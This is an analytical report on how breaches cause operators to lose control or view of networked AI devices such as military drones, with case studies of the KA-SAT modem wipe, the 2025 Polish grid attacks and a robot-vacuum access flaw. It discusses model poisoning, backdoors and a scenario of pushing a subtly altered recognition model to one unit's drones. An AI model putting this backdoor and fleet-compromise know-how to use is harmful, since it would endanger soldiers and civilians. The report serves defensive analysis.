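# Losing control of networked AI devices after a breach, and the effect on battlefield situational awareness

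## How networked AI devices are controlled and how control is lost

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on the device that senses or acts, or on a computer close to it, rather than in a distant data centre. Drones, ground robots, cameras and the controllers in power grids and waterworks now use it. Most of these devices are connected to a network, through which operators send them commands and software and receive their observations. An intruder on that network, or inside a device, can interfere with traffic in both directions, and operators may then be unable to direct their devices or unable to see what the devices are doing. In an army, this also harms commanders' understanding of a battle, because much of it comes from what such devices report.

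Training a model takes large datasets and a great deal of computing power, so developers do it in data centres. They then compress the trained model to fit a small processor and install it on the device, where it applies the patterns it learned to new data. According to *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, this appeals to militaries because the device reacts faster and keeps working when an enemy jams its link. An attacker can target the model either in the data centre where it is trained or on the device where it runs.

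### From the camera to the map and back

A small drone unit might have six reconnaissance quadcopters, two operators and a server in a vehicle a few kilometres back, and share a map with a battalion headquarters. When one drone films a road, a model on its processor detects a shape in the frame, draws a rectangle round it and labels it an armoured vehicle, with a confidence score. The drone's software adds the time and an estimated position and sends all this by radio, in a message far smaller than the video would have been. The server compares the message with reports from the other drones, to avoid counting the same vehicle twice, and puts a symbol on the map. An officer looks at the symbol and decides how to respond.

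The pieces of this loop exist. The Ukrainian firm TAF Industries sells a small attack drone with a module that outlines vehicles for the pilot and distinguishes between classes of vehicle, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian software also processes video feeds from the front, identifies targets and places them on a map. *Tactical Edge IoT in Defense and National Security* (Fraga-Lamas and Fernández-Caramés, 2023) describes the middle of the loop, in which devices in the field report to a server at a forward base, and a command centre combines part of that information with other sources. The result is the common operational picture, the shared display of friendly forces, enemy forces and terrain that commanders work from.

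Commands travel in the opposite direction, from the officer to the drone. The officer wants a closer look at the vehicle and tells an operator, whose ground station sends the drone a new course. Software on the drone checks that the order comes from an authorised station, turns the aircraft and reports its new position and battery level. Without that report, the operator cannot tell whether the drone is carrying out the order.

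Some commands are designed to let a device act without further operator control. Once the pilot of TAF's drone has confirmed an attack, the aircraft homes in on its target even if jamming cuts the link. This is not a problem as long as the pilot still wants the attack. But the pilot can no longer call the drone off if a friendly vehicle pulls up beside the target, even though there has been no breach.

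Behind the loop stands a management system, the servers and software through which an operator configures, updates and commands a fleet. A fleet here means many devices of one kind under one operator, usually with the same software and the same kind of keys. An attacker can enter at five points:

1. The management system. Whoever controls it can send genuine-looking commands or updates to every drone in the fleet at once.
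2. The device's own software. Malicious code on a drone can block commands, alter reports or copy the video to somebody else.
3. The model and its training. Poisoning means corrupting the data or updates from which a model learns, so that the trained model misbehaves. It can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
4. The sensor input. Here the attacker changes what reaches the drone, for instance with false satellite-navigation signals or with an adversarial example, an input designed to make a working model give a wrong output.
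5. The data shared between devices. In collaborative perception, where devices merge what they sense into one view, a single dishonest device can put a false object on everybody's map.

An attack through the sensors needs no break-in, so a search of the drone's software afterwards may turn up nothing.

### Loss of control and loss of view

The most exact terms for what an operator loses come from industrial control systems. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, with a separate version for these systems. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020), an entry in that version that does not mention AI, defines loss of control as a sustained condition in which operators cannot issue any commands even after the interference has stopped. In one of its examples, from 2026, intruders changed the passwords on internet-facing controllers at American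 water utilities, which locked the operators out of water towers and pumping equipment.

MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) includes the same attack because the utilities also could no longer monitor the equipment. Loss of view is a lasting failure of reporting that someone has to fix on site, by restarting the machine or operating it manually. The physical process may continue normally in the meantime. MITRE uses the milder terms denial of control and denial of view for interruptions that end when the interference ends.

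Each loss has a counterpart, called manipulation, in which the channel stays open and the attacker uses it. In manipulation of control, the attacker sends the commands. MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* cites a Polish student who captured the legitimate signals of the tram system in Łódź and replayed them from a remote control. In manipulation of view, the attacker falsifies the information that operators receive. The standard example in MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, which replayed earlier readings to the operators while the process did something else. Operators who trust a false display may also issue the harmful command themselves.

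These definitions need some adjustment for a battlefield. A water company can send an engineer with a laptop to regain control of a device, but an engineer cannot reach a quadcopter over enemy ground, and its battery may run out before the jamming stops. An interruption that would count as a temporary denial at a waterworks can therefore cause a drone unit to lose the aircraft.

"Control" also has other meanings that cause confusion. In American military usage, operational control is a legal and organisational matter: the authority to organise subordinate forces, assign them tasks and set their objectives, as the U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON* explains with reference to joint doctrine. A commander can have full operational control over a drone company while all of its drones are following someone else's commands.

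In AI safety, "loss of control" usually refers to an AI system escaping the control of the people who built or run it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared how different fields use the phrase and found no agreement between fields, and often none within them. In American defence documents, it refers to an adversary seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, stolen information, near-accidents in air combat, and interference with command and control. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path or that a remote pilot cannot command an unmanned aircraft. Writers on AI disagree about whether lost control can be regained. Stix and colleagues propose a scale that runs from minor deviations to human extinction.

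For a breached drone, "loss of control" has the meaning a remote pilot would give it. An intruder who seizes a drone controls it in place of its owner, whereas nobody controls an AI that has escaped its makers. The two situations could look alike from the ground station for a while, which is a practical reason to use separate terms for them.

### Four outcomes and an after-effect

A successful attack can leave a device disabled, taken over, misled or watched. A disabled device stops working or stops answering. A device that has been taken over follows the attacker's commands. A misled device still follows its owner's commands and runs as built, but it acts on false information or passes it on. A watched device works properly, but the enemy sees its sensor data or learns where it is. These outcomes can overlap. For example, an attacker who has taken over a reconnaissance drone will often prefer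 to leave it flying its normal route and watch its video.

Operators' loss of trust also outlasts the attack and can extend to devices the attacker never touched. Kott, Swami and West (2016) warned in *The Internet of Battle Things* that soldiers will make poorer use of a network when they worry that its information is untrustworthy or that the enemy controls parts of it, even if they are mistaken. After operators find that one of the six quadcopters is compromised, they may no longer be willing to rely on the other five, even though those are sound.

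### What each outcome does to situational awareness

Situational awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. The American engineer Mica Endsley developed this three-part definition. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a report for the US Air Force, applied it to combat. At level 1, perception, a person notices the relevant elements, such as four armoured vehicles and a fuel truck moving south on the east road. At level 2, comprehension, the person combines these in the light of a goal and understands that an enemy company is preparing to attack. At level 3, projection, the person foresees what will happen next, for example that the company will reach the bridge within the hour. A novice may perceive as much as an expert and still understand far less, because comprehension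 depends on recognising patterns from experience.

Endsley and Jones argue that situational awareness exists only in a person's mind. Information passes through a sensor, a technical system and a display before it reaches that person, and some can be lost at each transition. Edge AI adds another transition, in which the model on the drone reduces a video frame to a label and a position. Headquarters may never see the frame, so if the label is wrong, it may lack the evidence that would reveal the error.

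The 1997 report predates AI-equipped drones, but its levels sort the four outcomes fairly well.

| Outcome | Nearest industrial term | Where awareness suffers first |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Loss of control and loss of view | Level 1: observations stop arriving |
| Taken over | Manipulation of control | Level 3: the unit's own devices no longer behave as its officers foresee |
| Misled | Manipulation of view | Level 1, where false observations enter, and then level 2, where people draw the wrong meaning from them |
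| Watched | Theft of operational information | Level 3: the enemy acts on knowledge that the commander does not expect it to have |

A breach is least obvious when the enemy only watches. The commander's map remains correct in every detail, and the harm comes from what the enemy learns. Only the commander's forecasts of enemy actions go wrong, because they are based on the assumption that the enemy is guessing.

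Officers can plan around missing drone data if they know it is missing, but false data can mislead them without warning. Suppose the drone unit is watching two roads, and the battalion must send a supply column down one of them. If an intruder shuts down the three drones over the east road, their icons turn grey and that half of the map stops updating. The officer in charge knows what is missing and can hold the column, send it down the west road or send a scout. Now suppose the attacker tampers with the drones' model or messages, so that all three stay in the air and report that they are working normally but send no detections. The officer sees an empty east road on the map, has no sign that detections are missing, and sends the column down it.

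Endsley and Jones use a grid that sets the quality of a person's picture of the situation against the person's confidence in it. Someone who has a poor picture and knows it will hold back and look for more information. Someone with a poor picture and high confidence will act boldly and often draw others in. Endsley and Jones rank this as the most dangerous of the four combinations. The grid also explains why a breach may keep benefiting an attacker after the defenders have removed them, because people with a good picture but little confidence in it tend not to act on it.

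The grid is an argument rather than a measurement, but some evidence supports part of it. In a 1990 study of air-to-air combat, Endsley found that pilots with poor awareness did not necessarily perform badly if they realised it and changed their behaviour. But that realisation offers limited protection. Endsley and Jones report that in the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition destroyed the command systems that fed tracking data to Iraq's fighters and missiles, and attacked its telecommunications. Iraqi commanders almost certainly noticed, but noticing did them little good. A blank map is the better of the two when there is time to wait or another way to get the information, but there may be neither in the ten minutes before an assault.

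A false picture is harder to detect when everyone shares it. If two members of a crew hold different pictures, they can see from the disagreement that something needs checking. If both hold the same wrong picture, Endsley and Jones point out, they don't notice until an outside event reveals the error, such as a terrain warning where their picture shows no mountain. A common operational picture is meant to give everyone the same view, so it can remove the disagreement that would expose an error. If the neighbouring battalion had kept its own observers and its own map, somebody there might have questioned whether the road was empty.

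The two conditions also overlap. If the map shows no enemy symbols on an east road, there may be no enemy there or no drone observing it. Users can't tell which unless the map also shows the ground that drones currently cover. A disabled drone can therefore leave the map wrong, and a display that hides gaps in coverage helps the attacker.

### The Internet of Battle Things

The term "Internet of Battle Things", meaning a battlefield full of networked, partly intelligent devices, came from the US Army Research Laboratory. In November 2015 the laboratory held a planning meeting of scientists and military experts, and Kott, Swami and West published the resulting research agenda a year later. They expected the Internet of Battle Things to dominate warfare in 20 to 30 years. They considered a million devices per square kilometre a reasonable research target for a large city, where an army would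 also use civilian devices it does not own.

Much of the agenda concerned the enemy. Kott and colleagues foresaw malware on friendly devices, rogue devices slipped into the network, corruption of data on its way between devices, and false information fed to sensors. These threats cover most of the five points of attack. They were also uneasy about learning as a defence. A system that learns what is normal can flag what is abnormal, but an enemy can first teach it to accept a pattern as normal and then hide an attack inside that pattern. They saw the large number of devices as an advantage for the defender, because feeding consistent false information to many different sensors is difficult, and a force with plenty of cheap devices can discard the ones it suspects.

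Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, called malware on the devices perhaps the gravest danger. Kott also explained that ordinary network defence would fail on these devices because it sends security data to a central team of analysts, and jamming cuts the device off from that team. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, added attacks on learned perception to the list of dangers. By then researchers had shown that doctored inputs could fool image models in real surroundings as well as on a screen, and that an attacker needed no inside knowledge of the model.

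Abuzainab and Saad (2017), in *Dynamic Connectivity Game for Adversarial Internet of Battlefield Things Systems*, turned the contest into mathematics. Their starting point was that battlefield devices are small and cheap, lack strong security, and are therefore easy to compromise. Devices in the model report to a local collecting station, and the stations report to a central one that serves the commanders. In each round the attacker seizes one device or station and the defender answers, either by deploying a new one or by giving an existing one a new role. The attacker's payoff from seizing node *i* is roughly

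*(sum of the weights of all nodes cut off from the centre) − (cost of seizing i)*

A device's weight is the number of sensors it carries, and a collecting station has a greater weight than any device. Seizing an active station also cuts off everything that reports through it, so a station is the better target unless it is much harder to break into. In simulations, a defender who based each response on the current state of the network had up to 46 per cent fewer disconnected sensors than one who followed a simpler policy.

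The result assumes that the defender sees each move before replying and that a seized node drops out of the network. This fits attacks that disable devices but not attacks that mislead them. A misled device stays connected and keeps reporting, so the defender sees no move to respond to.

### How far edge AI has spread by 2026

Kott's timetable now looks slow, at least for drones. Russia and Ukraine have been increasing their efforts to build drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Machine vision lets a drone memorise an image of a target and stay locked on while it moves. By August 2026 Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies were producing AI-equipped drones, according to defence ministry figures in UNN's *More than 70 artificial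 intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*. Moise (2026), in *Ucraina transformă inteligența artificială într-un instrument militar*, dates the announcement to 18 August. The ministry wants the technology on every drone at the front, which implies that some still lack it, but UNN doesn't give the current share.

Jamming drives much of the move towards autonomous drones. A drone that can match the ground below against a stored map does not need satellite navigation, and one that can track a target by itself does not need a radio link for the last stretch. Fakti.bg's *Modern warfare! The Ukrainian army seeks to use drones* reports that the operator still decides whether to strike. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects that to continue for some time, because a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and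 threaten friendly forces or civilians. The operator would then have lost control without any attacker being involved.

Much also depends on the shared systems behind the drones. Between January and mid-November 2026, Ukrainian units used DELTA, their combat information system, to record more than 2 million drone strikes. The monthly count rose from about 106,000 in January to 257,000 in October, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026). These figures include strikes by drones with and without AI.

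Russia's use of AI is harder to measure. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that the first Shahed attack drone with a camera, an AI module and radio control was confirmed on 19 June 2025, and that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that selects targets on its own, that October. In Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, a Ukrainian air force colonel says that the newer, jet-powered Geran-4 also has machine vision, but concedes that the full extent of Russian AI use is difficult to judge. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the analyst Rob Lee says that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

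In the United States, the start-up Scout AI went further in a test. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and delegated it to models of about 10 billion parameters aboard a ground vehicle and several drones, and one of the drones destroyed a parked truck. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that the company estimated deployment was at least a year away. The US Army is building a new command network, NGC2. In civilian life, energy companies use edge devices to manage solar panels and batteries, and water companies use them to spot irregular pressure or quality. CSIS describes these as early deployments, which were made for efficiency rather than defence against intruders.

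Ukraine's speed is partly due to shared software and training data. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone AI software that manufacturers can fit to many types of drone. Fakti.bg reports that the defence ministry has given manufacturers access to a training platform with 5 million images of military equipment. Sharing saves each company from starting afresh, but one flaw in a module, or one batch of poisoned images, could reach many companies' products. Federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send only model updates to be combined, would move the risk of poisoning from the image store to the devices.

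It is hard to judge from outside whether any force has already lost an AI-equipped fleet to an intruder or a poisoned model. An army that had would have good reason to hide it. It might not even know, since a drone that flies off course or misses a tank looks much the same whether the cause is jamming, tampering or the ordinary recognition errors that Lee describes. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that it has not happened.

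## Satellite modems and power plants cut off from their operators

Two attacks on civilian networks show what happens when operators lose many devices at once. In February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe in one morning. In December 2025, attackers cut off more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites from the companies that run the local grid. In both cases, the attackers took over the connections that operators and service firms use to reach their equipment. Neither attack targeted AI, and investigators describe none on the devices, but a fleet of drones or AI cameras depends on the same kind of connection.

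### KA-SAT, 24 February 2022

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat had taken it over from the French operator Eutelsat the year before, but Eutelsat's Italian subsidiary Skylogic still ran the ground network. The network served 110,000 to 120,000 modems, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, which covers a 2023 talk by Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca.

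An operator with that many modems cannot visit each customer to change a setting, so it sends commands and software through a management network. Late in the afternoon of 23 February, the day before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone tried to log in to a VPN in Turin that administrators used to reach that network over the internet. Several attempts failed, and hours later one succeeded. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) attributes the breach to a misconfigured VPN appliance. The intruder moved through the trusted management segment to the part staff used to operate the network. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, an account of the same talk, adds that the intruder found servers listing how many modems were online, and then a server that delivered software updates to them.

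From there the attacker sent management commands to a large number of household modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, so the modems could no longer join the network. A Viasat official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hackers had used "the normal function of the management plane". The modems carried out the commands because they arrived by the proper route in the proper form.

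Viasat's staff first saw trouble at 03:02 UTC, when modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic. Other modems started to drop off the network around the same time. From 04:15, large numbers across Europe went offline within about 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect. Colaluca put the total at 40,000 to 45,000, at least a third of the network. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites the EU cybersecurity agency's lower figure of at least 27,000 devices.

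The flood of traffic was a second attack. Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that dropped off could not reconnect. When Viasat countered this, the attackers began blocking particular terminals, and they kept up their network attacks for weeks. Nine months after the first attack, Valentino quoted Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University in the magazine *Aerospace America*. Falco saw no empirical evidence for the second attack and pointed out that a wiped modem cannot send anything. But modems that the attackers had not wiped could have sent the traffic, and Viasat has since described these attacks in much more detail.

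### Viasat's account and the AcidRain analysis

In its first statement, on 30 March 2022, Viasat did not explain how legitimate commands could have destroyed the contents of a modem's memory. A day later, *AcidRain*, by Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen of the security company SentinelOne, offered an explanation. The two researchers had found a program that somebody in Italy had uploaded to a public malware-scanning site on 15 March. The program deletes files, overwrites the device's storage and restarts the device, which then no longer works. The pattern it writes matched the one in the memory of attacked modems.

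The wiper tries every likely storage name in turn. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen concluded that its makers either did not know the modem well or wanted a tool they could reuse on other equipment. They argued that the attackers had pushed the wiper to the modems through the management system, and called this a supply-chain attack. Viasat had said that it found no supply-chain interference and no tampering with modem software. After the analysis appeared, Viasat confirmed that the attackers had run the wiper on the modems with a legitimate management command.

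The researcher Ruben Santamarta compared the memory of a wiped modem with that of a working one. In Reversemode's *VIASAT incident* (2022), he describes a management function that could install and run any program on the modem without checking a cryptographic signature. Santamarta did not claim that the attackers had used this function, though that would fit what Viasat later confirmed.

In 2022 Viasat had no evidence that anyone had misused its normal update processes, but Colaluca said in 2023 that the attackers had reached the server that delivers updates. Both statements can be true if the attackers used the server but bypassed the usual update procedure. The difference hardly matters to the owner of a fleet, because either way a single login led to a machine that could run a program on tens of thousands of devices. Even in 2023, Viasat did not know how the attackers had got into the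 VPN. Colaluca ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw, and said the company had considered whether an insider was involved.

### Wind turbines that kept turning

The most visible damage outside Ukraine was in central Europe, where the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). The turbines kept generating electricity. Enercon said in a statement carried by Evwind that they were running in automatic mode and could regulate themselves.

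Enercon's service staff could no longer see or correct faults remotely, and the company asked owners to report irregularities themselves. But the grid operators still had unrestricted access and could reduce a turbine's output if the grid required it, as Enercon noted in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service.

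According to Saunders and Colaluca's *Defending KA-SAT*, Viasat found in less than 36 hours that something had overwritten the modems' memory in a distinctive pattern, but repair took far longer. Over-the-air updates restored some modems. A factory reset could restore the others, but Viasat judged that shipping new modems was the most efficient way to get customers back online, and it had shipped nearly 30,000 by 30 March. Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) that the modems "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out".

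At the wind farms, Enercon's technicians replaced the damaged hardware or installed a mobile-phone link. On 22 March, almost four weeks after the attack, 677 farms were back online and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April, Enercon had reconnected more than 95 per cent of the turbines. The company said a key difficulty was that many farms had no backup link.

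### What the Ukrainian army lost

American and European officials believe the attack was meant to disrupt Ukrainian government and military communications, and in May 2022 Britain, the United States and the EU formally blamed Russia. Reuters examined government contracts showing that KA-SAT had provided internet access to Ukrainian military and police units. Viasat said that government users it served directly were unaffected, but military units could have been using terminals on the consumer part of the network, which Skylogic ran.

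In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Journalists took this to mean military communications, but Zhora later corrected that reading in an interview with the journalist Kim Zetter. According to Zetter's article *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he said that the armed forces used satellite links only as a backup to land lines, which kept working, and that leaders continued to coordinate with troops.

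Some readers objected that Zhora was retreating from his earlier statement. They also pointed out that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. Zetter checked the recording and found that Zhora had never mentioned the military when he spoke of a huge loss. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian forces told Zetter that the forces had too few Viasat terminals for the attack to have a huge effect, and that mobile phone service never went down.

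Outside analysts mostly support the later version. EuRepoC (2023), a European research project that catalogues cyber incidents, judged the effect on military and police communications to be limited. A Carnegie Endowment study describes it as plausible but unconfirmed that the attack worsened front-line communications, and gives more weight to Russian jamming in the battle for Kyiv. The clearest account of commanders losing touch with their troops is a *Washington Post* report, cited by Zetter, in which Ukrainian commanders had to travel to their soldiers' positions to give orders. The report attributes this to jamming and does not mention Viasat.

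The public evidence therefore suggests that the army lost a reserve channel, but the effect on particular units is unknown. A wartime official has reasons to play down a weakness, and no unit has published records that would show how it was affected. If Zhora is right, the army kept its picture of the battle because it had another way to communicate, which many of the German wind farms lacked.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

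In Poland, during a spell of frost and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers, and an unrelated manufacturing company. They did not need a central server to do so. The main source is the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, published a month later.

A wind or solar farm feeds electricity into the grid through a substation, which usually has no staff. A controller in the substation, called a remote terminal unit, reports conditions to the grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. A firewall with a built-in VPN lets maintenance firms connect from outside. The attackers entered through these firewalls and wrecked the controllers. The grid operators could then no longer receive data from the sites or send them commands. Electricity kept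 flowing because turbines and solar panels can generate without the controller. CERT Polska classified the result as both loss of view and loss of control, using the terms in MITRE's catalogue.

At most of the affected farms, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware (a device's basic software) onto Hitachi controllers, making them restart endlessly. They deleted the files on controllers from the Polish firm Mikronika. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. They wiped some of the on-site computers that display the substation's status. They reset the small converters that link older equipment to the network, then gave them new passwords and unreachable network addresses to slow repairs. Finally, they reset the firewalls, which erased most traces of how they had got in.

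The weaknesses were basic:

- The firewalls' VPN login was open to the internet and required only a password. Some of the firewalls had also gone for long periods with known security flaws.
- Companies in the industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have opened several. CERT Polska could not confirm this because the logs were gone.
- The controllers, relays and converters that the attackers damaged still had their default passwords.
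- Some of the Hitachi controllers could check the digital signature on new firmware, but nobody had switched the check on. It also had a flaw that would have let an attacker get round it.

Small differences between sites limited the damage. Where a display computer had a different administrator password, the attackers tried to guess it, failed, and left the machine intact. The destruction was at least partly automated and moved from one network address to the next. If it failed on one device, it did not continue along that part of the network, so a single device that withstood the attack could protect the ones after it.

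Dragos, an American industrial security firm, worked on the response to the attack. Its report, *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, explains why so many sites were compromised together. Small energy sites are built cheaply, need remote access for maintenance, and often share a standard configuration, so an attack that works at one will work at others. The attackers could treat the 30 substations much like a single fleet, although no common management system linked them.

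It is less clear how close Poland came to a blackout. CERT Polska considered that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the sites, but that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid at that time. A senior minister said that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout, while the Polish government stressed in *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) that there had been none. For the wind and solar farms, CERT Polska's assessment is more convincing because it rests on an analysis of the capacity involved. It does not cover what would have happened if the attackers had gained access to many more sites, which is the danger Dragos emphasises.

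Intruders had been active in the large heat and power plant's network on and off since the spring, and on 29 December they tried to erase its computers with a wiper that CERT Polska calls DynoWiper. Security software stopped it after it had started on more than 100 machines. The only AI use in CERT Polska's account was by the attackers, who probably had a language model write much of a different wiper that they used against the manufacturing company.

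### A second plant, reached through a private mobile network

On the morning of 29 December 2025, the steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at a smaller heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed that they had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day. The investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* on 8 August 2026.

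The attackers had come from a wind farm. Polish grid operators require their communication with a substation's controller to run over a serial line, a simple type of connection that makes it harder to attack the operator from a compromised site. The wind farm met this requirement, but no rule covered the administration page of the mobile router that carried the connection. The router was also attached to the network behind the captured firewall. CERT Polska could not determine how the attackers logged in to the router, but from there they reached the private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites.

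This network was separate from the public internet, but any device on it could contact any other. From 18 December the attackers searched it repeatedly. They found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its default password, and used it to get into the plant's control systems. They then spent a week exploring.

On 29 December the attackers were active in the plant from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m. They stopped the industrial controllers and locked them with a password. Operators began recovery at about 7:30, unaware that the attackers were still inside. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups, which kept the outage short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs. Before leaving, the attackers opened the plant's supervisory system, most likely to check what they had achieved, and then destroyed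 the controller they had entered through.

CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used a private mobile network in this way. It found that the same open configuration was common in Poland, and believes it is widespread in other countries. It advises companies that cannot verify the security of such a network to trust it no more than the internet. A drone or sensor fleet that communicates over a private mobile network would have the same weakness if all the devices on the network could reach one another.

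### Static Tundra or Sandworm

Investigators disagreed about who was behind the Polish attacks. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and hacked routers largely matched those of Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. Nobody had publicly described destructive attacks by this group before. The Slovak security company ESET attributed DynoWiper with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. It cited similarities with another wiper it had seen in Ukraine, the way the attackers distributed the program, and Sandworm's history of attacking energy companies. Dragos also named a group that overlaps with Sandworm, with moderate confidence.

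The two sides were partly looking at different evidence. ESET's attribution covers only the wiper, and ESET allowed that another group might have carried out earlier stages of the attack, as it had seen happen in Ukraine in 2025. CERT Polska noticed similarities to Sandworm's tools but found them too general to prove anything. The infrastructure seems the stronger clue, since it is easier to imitate how a wiper works than to borrow another group's network of hacked machines. The two groups could still have cooperated.

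The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that Britain and the EU formally blamed Center 16, the FSB's signals intelligence arm, on 13 July 2026, siding with CERT Polska. Russia denies carrying out such operations. CERT Polska's August analysis does not name a culprit for the attack on the smaller plant, The Record notes, although the route through the wind farm links it closely to the other attacks.

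### Repairing a fleet by hand

In both cases the attackers disabled the communications equipment, and the machines connected to it kept working. A wind turbine can tolerate this because it can regulate itself and its task stays the same from day to day. But a reconnaissance drone that can no longer report may complete its flight and still be useless to the officer waiting for its pictures.

The two attacks were harmful largely because the damage took much more effort to repair than to cause. At KA-SAT, one set of commands did most of its damage within an hour, but the wind farms needed about eight weeks to recover. The smaller Polish plant resumed operation quickly because its operators were on site and had backups of the control programs. An unstaffed substation has nobody on site to restore the programs, and the attackers changed passwords and addresses to slow repairs further. For a military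 fleet, the number of spare units and technicians near the front may matter more than how fast headquarters can diagnose the fault.

Protections such as signed updates, network segmentation and limits on how many devices one command can reach would have reduced the damage. They can't restore a device that has already been wiped, which must be replaced or restored by someone who connects to it with a cable.

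### When the same path delivers AI models

If the server that updates a fleet of drones also sends them new recognition models, an intruder who controlled it could wipe every drone or do something less conspicuous. The crudest of the less conspicuous options is to delete or damage only the model file, which would give an officer a falsely empty map, as in the example of the supply column. Viasat noticed its losses because modems vanished from the network, but these drones would stay online, so a similar check would not detect the problem.

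A more ambitious attacker could install a model that works normally except on one type of vehicle. This takes more skill than wiping memory, because the attacker has to understand the model and test the altered version, whereas the makers of AcidRain could write one program that suited many devices. But a server that distributes models probably stores copies of them, so the break-in might also give the attacker a model to alter. The attacker could then send the altered model only to one brigade's drones, as the KA-SAT attackers targeted particular terminals.

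The drones could be easier to repair than the modems were. If they still accept commands and the owner has regained control of the server, the owner can send them a sound model over the network without anyone touching the aircraft. The owner can find altered copies by comparing each drone's file with a trusted original, provided the intruder had no access to the original. This comparison won't detect corruption introduced during training, because the original will contain it too.

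If a drone's model has been altered, operators have the harder task of working out when that happened and which of the drone's reports since then are unreliable. The drone may have been adding false information to the common operational picture for weeks, whereas a wiped modem sends none.

Someone also has to suspect an attack. When a turbine stopped at the smaller Polish plant, the staff blamed the contractors. A drone unit could just as easily blame ordinary recognition errors for a few extra missed tanks. CERT Polska recognised the attack on the plant by comparing it with other incidents on the same day. A drone unit would likewise need someone who sees the results of many units and notices that one is missing more tanks than the rest.

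## Commercial robots and cameras that outsiders could take over or watch

The KA-SAT attackers had to break into a management network before they could reach the modems, but in early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, reached thousands of robot vacuums in other people's homes by logging in as an ordinary customer. A manufacturer's mass-produced devices usually share a design and servers, and sometimes keys, so a mistake in any of these can expose every device it has sold. Researchers have found such mistakes in vacuums and walking robots. Russian military intelligence has also targeted poorly protected cameras, most of them in Ukraine, and has probably used some to track aid shipments into the country.

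### A vacuum owner with access to 7,000 homes

The Romo is the first robot vacuum from DJI, a Chinese company better known for its drones. It has a camera and a microphone, and it draws a floor plan of the home it cleans. Azdoufal owned one and wanted to steer it with a PlayStation 5 controller instead of DJI's phone app. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the app communicated with DJI's servers, then built a program that communicated with them in the same way. The program connected using a security token, a piece of data that proved he owned his vacuum.

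DJI's servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). Azdoufal found he could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that the machines responded to him as their operator.

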